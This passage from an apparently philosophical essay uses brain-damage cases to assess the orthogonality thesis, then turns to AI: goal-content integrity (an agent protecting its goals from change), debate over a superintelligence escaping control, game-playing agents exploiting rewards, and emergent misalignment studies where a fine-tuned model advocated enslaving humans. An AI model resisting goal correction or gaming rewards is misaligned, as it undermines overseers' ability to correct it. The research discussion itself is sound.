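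On the whole, Roskies has the stronger argument in this part of the dispute. EVR learned his morality while he was healthy, and nothing known about ventromedial damage suggests that it erases what someone already believes. She compares such patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories but still believe their old ones.

### Whether the patients are unmotivated

Roskies's third premise is weaker. Strong internalism requires only *some* motivation, so to refute it she needs patients who have none. Kennett and Fine suggest that the patients are motivated. The failures Damasio describes in EVR's life mostly harmed EVR and his family, and many look like failures of execution. A man who spends the day washing his hair may still want to go to work. An amoralist is also supposed to be strong-willed, so someone who can't carry out his plans is a poor example of one.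 The missing sweat response doesn't prove that the patients lack motivation either, since a person can presumably keep a promise without sweating.

Lockwood's experiment provides better evidence about motivation, because patients with ventromedial damage put less effort than other people into earning money for a stranger. But they still did some work, as an internalist would expect if their moral motivation had weakened without disappearing. Nobody asked them whether they thought they ought to work harder. To test the third premise fairly, researchers would have to ask each patient what he ought to do and then give him the chance to do it at some sacrifice to himself.

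Jasser instead takes EVR's failure to look after himself as a sign that his problem involved norms of every kind, including prudence. She thinks internalism should concern what a person judges he ought to do all things considered. On her view, such patients hardly recognise these requirements, so they are not examples of people who sincerely judge that they ought to act but remain unmoved.

But much of her evidence comes from psychopaths. In a 1995 study by James Blair, psychopathic prisoners did not distinguish moral offences, such as hitting a child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Jasser lists the same deficit among the features of ventromedial damage. Roskies, however, says these patients seem able to draw the distinction, and cites Saver and Damasio's study. None of the five tasks in that study, as Damasio describes them, directly tests whether patients can distinguish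 moral offences from breaches of convention. EVR's sophisticated moral reasoning is hard to reconcile with an inability to recognise norms, though he may have been better at discussing them than at noticing when they applied to him.

Cholbi's last defence was that internalism best explains why moral beliefs often move people. Roskies instead proposes that, in a healthy brain, the ventromedial cortex connects moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation, and that damage can cut this connection. Both explanations fit ordinary people equally well, but hers also explains why injury to a particular region would make a difference.

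A weaker internalism, which says only that moral beliefs *normally* motivate, is consistent with this evidence. But it can't support the argument that intelligence limits goals, because a highly intelligent agent might not be normal in the relevant way. That argument needs the strong version, which EVR's case makes less plausible but does not refute.

### Damage in childhood

EVR had decades to learn right from wrong before his tumour. In 1999, Steven Anderson and his colleagues examined two young adults whose brain injuries came too early for that. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with attentive parents and had well-adjusted siblings.

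Greene and Haidt recount that these patients lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse. They did reasonably well on IQ tests but badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Unlike EVR, they also lacked moral knowledge. They approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Both failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman also did badly at card sorting, so their intellect was not wholly spared.

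Later work in Iowa found a similar contrast. People with early ventromedial damage more often approved of breaking moral rules or harming others for their own benefit, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. Koenigs's patients, who were injured as adults, rejected harming others for plainly selfish reasons.

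Roskies explains the difference by proposing that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. This seems plausible, because children learn morality partly by minding when someone scolds them or when they have made someone cry. By age three, the girl in the 1999 study hardly responded to punishment. She still learned to read and write, so she could acquire other kinds of knowledge.

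These patients bear on the first premise of the argument about intelligent agents, that intelligence would discover which acts are wrong. The two young adults had normal intelligence, good parents and years of instruction, but they did not reach an ordinary adult understanding of morality. If feelings are necessary for learning values, intelligence alone may not lead to moral knowledge. The evidence is limited, though, because a much more intelligent person might have worked out by reasoning what these two failed to learn through feeling. They also aren't examples of a change in goals, because they never acquired the values that most people have.

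The case of a man known as JP, born in Kentucky in 1912, complicates the dispute. Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022), in *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, traced records of his whole life and found a film of doctors dissecting his brain in 1977. The film showed massive damage to both frontal lobes, worse on the right. The damage probably came from bleeding caused by instruments during his delivery.

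JP was elaborately well-mannered, and doctors usually put his IQ between 90 and 105. He also stole cars, drove them in whatever direction they had been facing until the petrol ran out, and then phoned his parents to collect him. He once took a young woman to dinner in Kentucky, and while she was in the restroom he took her purse and went to Alabama. Police arrested him twelve times between the ages of 19 and 31, never for violence. When he was evaluated at 13, his ability to plan and to learn from experience was worse than an average seven-year-old's, so his normal IQ is a misleading measure of how well his intelligence had survived.

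Unlike the two patients in the 1999 study, JP had an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract, but he didn't apply it to himself. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that he may have learned the rules by rote. If so, his moral judgements were hollow, much as critics say EVR's were. Roskies could consistently accept this about JP and deny it about EVR, who learned his morality while he still had normal feelings. But the two men might have given the same answers to a moral questionnaire, so it would not show on its own which of them believed what he said.

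## Whether the cases support the independence of goals and intelligence

People use the word "orthogonality" for Bostrom's thesis and for several stronger claims. A patient's case can support one of these claims but be irrelevant to another.

### Four claims

1. Possibility: an agent could exist that combines high intelligence with almost any final goal.
2. No correlation: among agents that actually exist, knowing how intelligent one is tells you nothing about what it wants.
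3. No convergence: as agents become more intelligent, their final goals do not become more alike.
4. Separate parts: one component of a mind holds its goals and another works out how to achieve them, so a change to one need not affect the other.

Goals and intelligence can be correlated even if many combinations of them are possible. A jockey could be seven feet tall, but jockeys are on average much shorter than other people. The possibility of many combinations also doesn't show that goals and intelligence are separate parts of the mind, since both might depend on the same machinery.

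Bostrom claims only that different combinations of intelligence and goals are possible "in principle", and he adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. His argument doesn't require goals and intelligence to be separate parts of a mind, because he allows for intelligent systems with nothing like human beliefs and desires. He also gives a reason to doubt that intelligent agents would converge on the same goals. An agent is more likely to get what it now wants if it keeps wanting it, so it has a reason to protect its final goals from change, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

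Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower version of possibility, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for an agent to use. He aims to show only that the combinations of goals and intelligence can exist, not that the two vary freely over time. For machines that people could actually build, he makes the even weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their goals very little. He argues at length against convergence. As for separate parts, he points out that if programmers wrote an AI's goal into it as a formula for scoring outcomes, the thesis would be trivially true, because they could swap one formula for another. He therefore concentrates on harder cases, including neural networks and human beings.

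Neither of them really defends the claim that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated. Armstrong opens with a list of great scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through vindictive (Newton) to evil (Ted Kaczynski), and takes it as a hint that intelligence doesn't affect ethics much. But the list can't show how morals vary with intelligence, because everyone on it was brilliant.

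*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI defend only the possibility that intelligence and goals are independent, then reason as if they had shown something stronger, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. One could easily make the same mistake with patients. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis more modestly: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

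### The claims against the cases

| Evidence | Possibility | No correlation | No convergence | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour (the schoolteacher, the paediatrician) | Weak support: intellect was impaired or barely tested | No bearing: single cases | No bearing | No bearing: a tumour can press on several regions at once |
| Focal lesion (gourmands, smokers, ventromedial patients) | Support, for a few goals | Weak support: smokers who lost the addiction had similar IQs to those who kept it | Almost no bearing | Support from the smokers, counter-evidence from EVR |
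| Dopamine agonist | Support, mostly for stronger desires | Weak counter-evidence: patients with a disorder are slower to switch between rules | No bearing | Counter-evidence: dopamine is involved in both learning and wanting |
| Dementia | Weak support: values change early, but intellect is often declining too | Weak counter-evidence: the new artists had kept more of their intellect than other patients | No bearing | Weak support: Alzheimer's disease shows roughly the reverse pattern |

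The entries under "no correlation" are weak because these studies compare patients who changed with patients who didn't. A link between slow rule-switching and compulsive gambling in Parkinson's disease is evidence about who is vulnerable to a drug, but very little evidence about whether clever people in general want different things from everyone else.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether the brain keeps values and problem-solving in separate places. Damage to the ventromedial cortex can weaken concern for others while leaving IQ high, as we would expect if the two were separate. But a drug that acts on dopamine may distort a patient's predictions and desires together. Goals and intelligence could still be independent in principle, since that doesn't depend on how the brain is arranged.

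### What the patients add

Suppose intelligence alone fixed what a person wants, so that his goals *g* were a function of his intelligence *i*:

*g* = *f*(*i*).

Nobody needs a brain scan to refute this, because two healthy people with the same IQ often want different things. Someone who believes in a close link would do better to say that intelligence and knowledge together fix a person's goals:

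*g* = *f*(*i*, *k*),

where *k* stands for everything he has learned and lived through. Comparing two healthy people can't test this version, since no two of them have the same *k*. Comparing a patient with himself comes much closer. The heavy smoker whose "body forgot the urge to smoke" knew almost exactly as much about cigarettes the day after his stroke as the day before. No argument or discovery came in between. If his intelligence was also unchanged, then the function has to include something else, in his case the state of his left insula.

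The best argument that the cases support the thesis is that a small physical change redirected what one man pursued, without going through his reasons. This argument depends on *i* having stayed the same, and nobody measured it before his stroke. But a loss of general ability would be an odd explanation for losing one habit overnight.

If good reasoning led people towards particular goals, a patient who still reasoned well and remembered his old life should drift back to his old goals. The gourmands did not return to theirs over eight years. George knew when to leave the casino but still felt the urge to stay.

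The gourmand patients are less useful here because preferring restaurants to home cooking isn't a mistake that reasoning could correct. EVR is a better example, because his moral reasoning was excellent and he knew that things no longer moved him, yet neither brought the feelings back. His case suggests that reasoning well about values doesn't automatically restore the capacity to be moved by them.

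Armstrong describes two ways of giving an AI new goals that resemble what happened to these patients. The first is to edit the goals directly. For example, he imagines taking the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". The second is for programmers to flip a few bits at random, accept that the agent will probably lose some intelligence, and then improve it until it is clever again. Armstrong expects the improvements to undo some but not all of the random changes, so some of the new goals should survive.

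Regard's gourmand patients went through something like the second procedure, since they largely recovered their other abilities but kept their passion for food. Armstrong's proposal about software was speculative, but these patients are some evidence that the same sequence can happen in a brain.

### Ordinary goals at a fixed level of intelligence

The patients came to want good food, casinos, sex and useless objects, or to care less about other people. Many healthy people are like this too. Bostrom's examples are goals unlike these, such as counting sand and maximising paperclips, so even a perfect case would support only a small part of his thesis.

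Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to expect such a narrow range. He argues that natural selection gave organisms values that serve survival, growth and reproduction, and that knowledge evolved alongside those values to serve the same ends. If he is right, damage to an evolved brain might strengthen some drives and weaken others, but it would be unlikely to produce a drive to make paperclips.

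Armstrong's partial answer is that if any human has ever had a goal, however pathological, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal. They could then push the goal further by rewarding more and more extreme behaviour. On this view the odd cases matter most, such as the patient who collected only electrical appliances and the one whose values centred on pigs. A defender can add that lesions are a very imprecise way to change goals, so their failure to produce a sand-counter is weak evidence of what a skilled designer could do.

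These replies are reasonable, but they use the patients only as a starting point and rest on what designers could do. The cases themselves support the claim that intelligence can be combined with several goals, but not that it can be combined with almost any goal.

The cases also hold intelligence roughly constant, which is what makes them informative about possibility and almost useless on convergence. Treat a patient before and after his illness as two agents, A and B. Let *g*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *g*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) be the goals each would have at intelligence *i*, and let *d* measure how different two sets of goals are. The patient shows at most that

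*d*(*g*<sub>A</sub>(100), *g*<sub>B</sub>(100)) > 0.

Someone who believes in convergence can accept this, because he claims only that

*d*(*g*<sub>A</sub>(*i*), *g*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)) → 0 as *i* → ∞.

No number of observations near an IQ of 100, or even 143, could rule that out.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the same issue as a question about which goals an AI could settle on if it kept revising its goal. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality holds, but on only one if there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that the number of such goals might lie somewhere in between.

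A defender of independence has to argue against convergence without relying on the patients. Armstrong imagines designers who have some goal *G*, suspect that superintelligent machines tend to drift towards other goals, and do everything they can to prevent it. If convergence is true, they must fail for nearly every *G*, however hard they try. He also considers an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. Anyone could connect an oracle to a less intelligent machine with goal *G*, which would query the oracle about the results of each possible action and pick the one that best served *G*. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal *G*. So if convergence is true, it must be impossible to build an oracle that people could use in this way.

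Both arguments are fairly persuasive against strict convergence. As Armstrong concedes, they are weaker against the idea that intelligent agents might be unable to have some kinds of goal.

### Weak control and mistaken means

Many of the patients probably never acquired a new final goal. Some lost the ability to resist an old temptation, and others, like the learner in the betting example, may have misjudged a means to an old goal. A critic can fairly say that these cases don't support a thesis about final goals.

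The defender should give those cases up, because one good case is enough to show that independence is possible. The remaining candidates include the journalist who became a food columnist, the smoker who lost his urge, and Lockwood's ventromedial patients, but each has a gap. Nobody reported an IQ for the journalist. The smoker may have lost only the desire for a means to comfort. Lockwood's patients may have helped others less because they no longer felt guilty about refusing.

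The gaps are in different places, though, and this helps the defender. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such cases and that each has a 30% chance of being a genuine change of final goal with intellect intact. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is genuine is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%.

Treating the five cases as independent evidence is generous. If IQ tests routinely miss a kind of reasoning that this sort of damage impairs, all five could fail for the same reason.

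A defender's choice of patients also matters. Häggström suggests that one of the best human approximations to a single-minded machine, which he describes as having a clear goal and not being distracted from it, is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. Of Frankfurt's addicts, only the willing one fits. George and the elderly carpenter were both unwilling, so they are poor models of such a machine. The contented gourmand is a much better one.

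### Whether valuing is part of reasoning

EVR scored well on tests but could no longer manage his life. If damage to the brain's system for valuing things always has this effect, then valuing is part of practical reasoning, and patients with such damage have lost some intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Heylighen gives a general argument for this conclusion. An agent that tried to examine every consequence of every option would never finish. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

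30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>

sequences to consider, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. Researchers in AI call this the frame problem. Heylighen thinks organisms escape it because their values act as filters, picking out the few things worth attending to. Separate the intelligence from the values, he argues, and it has no way of knowing what is relevant. EVR, with his afternoons lost to sorting documents, looks very much like a man whose filter has failed.

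This is a serious objection, but it shows only that an intelligent agent needs some working values, not that it needs particular ones. A machine devoted to making paperclips would also have a filter, which would pick out things relevant to that goal, such as wire. The journalist's new passion gave him enough direction to build a second career. Lockwood's ventromedial patients cared less about a stranger's earnings but still chose sensibly for themselves. So people's values can apparently change without their losing the ability to choose, at least when the brain damage is less disruptive than EVR's.

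Heylighen would answer that one overriding goal is too rigid to do the filtering, because the agent would have to trace each step's effect on the final total. In his view, people cope because they have many values, which often conflict, and different ones dominate in different circumstances. But his own example of chess programs counts against this. They aim only at winning, and they play better than any human because they can recognise promising positions without following every line to the end. We can't learn from these patients whether rules of thumb serving a single goal could do the same job outside a game.

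In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's related suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that a critic of orthogonality has to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

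Some people injured as adults have lost much of their concern for others but kept high IQs, so such concern doesn't seem necessary for having the abilities IQ tests measure. The two people injured in infancy never acquired ordinary moral concern and also failed a puzzle that required planning ahead, which is what Railton's suggestion about learning would predict. But the same injury could have harmed moral learning and planning separately, and two cases are too few to show which happened.

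### Patients who reflect on their new goals

Patients who think about their new goals can reach opposite conclusions about them. The elderly carpenter was ashamed of his, while the gourmands were glad of theirs.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept that any goal can go with instrumental intelligence. But they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence would make it able to reflect on its goals and revise them.

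Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which reflection on one's goals might fail. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström replied by going through the same four, and for each there is a patient whose case illustrates it.

| How reflection might fail | A patient who roughly fits | Häggström on a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
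| It is unable to reflect on its goals | The shy schoolteacher with dementia, who did not see that her personality had changed | Ruled out by the definition of superintelligence |
| It is able to reflect but doesn't | Gamblers who see no problem and say nothing unless a doctor asks | Would sometimes reflect; unclear how often |
| It reflects and keeps the goal | The gourmands | The usual result |
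| It reflects and rejects the goal but doesn't act on the revision | The elderly carpenter | Ruled out, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

All four failures seem to occur in people, including some who did well on cognitive tests. Müller and Cannon said only that people sometimes revise their goals, so the patients don't refute them. But the patients do show that being able to reflect doesn't guarantee that a person will change course.

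The cases also suggest how people reflect on their goals. Häggström argues that anyone assessing a goal must judge it by what they already care about. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which policy led to more paperclips, and would nearly always stick to paperclips. Applied to patients, this suggests that someone will disown a new urge if it conflicts with enough of his surviving older values, and will welcome it if those values are gone or don't conflict with it. The carpenter still had his religious principles and judged himself by them, while the journalist presumably had no principle against enjoying food.

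That explanation is plausible but hard to test on existing cases, because often the main evidence that a patient's old values survived is that he disowned the urge. A doctor could test it better by recording what else the patient cares about before asking what he thinks of his new behaviour.

Müller and Cannon could reply that Häggström assumes no goal is really better than another. If some are better, a patient who had lost the relevant values might still reason his way back to them. Häggström admits that his argument might fail if there were moral truths that every intelligent agent would discover and be moved by. None of the patients described here clearly recovered a lost value by reasoning alone, and the people injured in infancy didn't reason their way to ordinary morality either. This is some evidence against Müller and Cannon, though only at human levels of intelligence.

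Seeking treatment is also a way of revising one's goals. Bostrom notes that an agent with preferences about its own goals may have reason to change them, despite goal-content integrity. The men in the degarelix trial, who had sought help for their urges, are examples. The gourmands, who wanted no treatment, behaved as goal-content integrity would predict. Nobody knows which response is more common, because patients who like their new goals have little reason to see a doctor.

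Later writers have mostly answered Müller and Cannon by separating ability from motive. Dung grants that a superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than any human and be perfectly able to reconsider its goals. But it might not want to, because a change would usually be a loss by the standard of its present goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the ability to question goals "wisdom" and uses "intelligence" only for the ability to pursue whatever goal the agent has. This keeps the independence thesis true, but partly by definition. Müller and Cannon could still ask whether a machine could become superintelligent without also becoming wise.

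### Evolved brains and built machines

Even a case in which a patient's goals changed and their intellect was fully spared would be evidence only about human brains. Dung allows that the orthogonality thesis might hold for AI but not for people. Reinforcement learning provides evidence for orthogonality in machines that doesn't depend on neurology. Engineers choose a reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns it. The same methods work for a great many rewards, including silly ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly.

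A defender of independence can reply that if goals can change while intellect survives even in a brain, where evolution has entangled the two, they should be easier to separate in a machine whose goal is written in a separate line of code. This is a good argument about machines of that type but a poor one about language models, which learn facts and values from the same texts.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, makes a broader claim about agents. Its author accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but cites Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" to deny that beliefs and values can be cleanly separated,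 and doubts that a mind could keep a goal as dumb as making paperclips through unlimited reflection. These objections challenge the claims that beliefs and values are separate parts of a mind and that greater intelligence doesn't lead minds toward similar goals, but they do little to challenge the claim that a highly intelligent mind with almost any goal is possible.

Researchers can also alter a language model and test it before and after, which is rarely feasible with a patient. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes further training of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and advocated enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports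 that 6,000 examples were enough to make 20% of its answers to a set of test questions harmful in this way, up from none. The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. This is a difficulty for Heylighen's argument, because a little extra training made the supposedly implausible answers fairly common. Lost restraint doesn't explain the result well, since the altered models usually still refused openly harmful requests. But Betley and colleagues describe the new behaviour as "non-goal-directed", so it isn't a clear case of a new final goal.

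It is less certain that the models' general ability survived. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. Stopping the training early usually prevented it and kept over 90% of performance on the trained task, but performance on one task is a narrow measure, much like a patient's score on a single test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that lost capability can look like bad values in the usual evaluations. Their benchmark measures capability, coherence and eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models before and after 13 kinds of training. Models with nearly the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways. Both Betley and colleagues and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect stronger in more capable or larger models, so greater ability did not protect a model's values from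 bad training.
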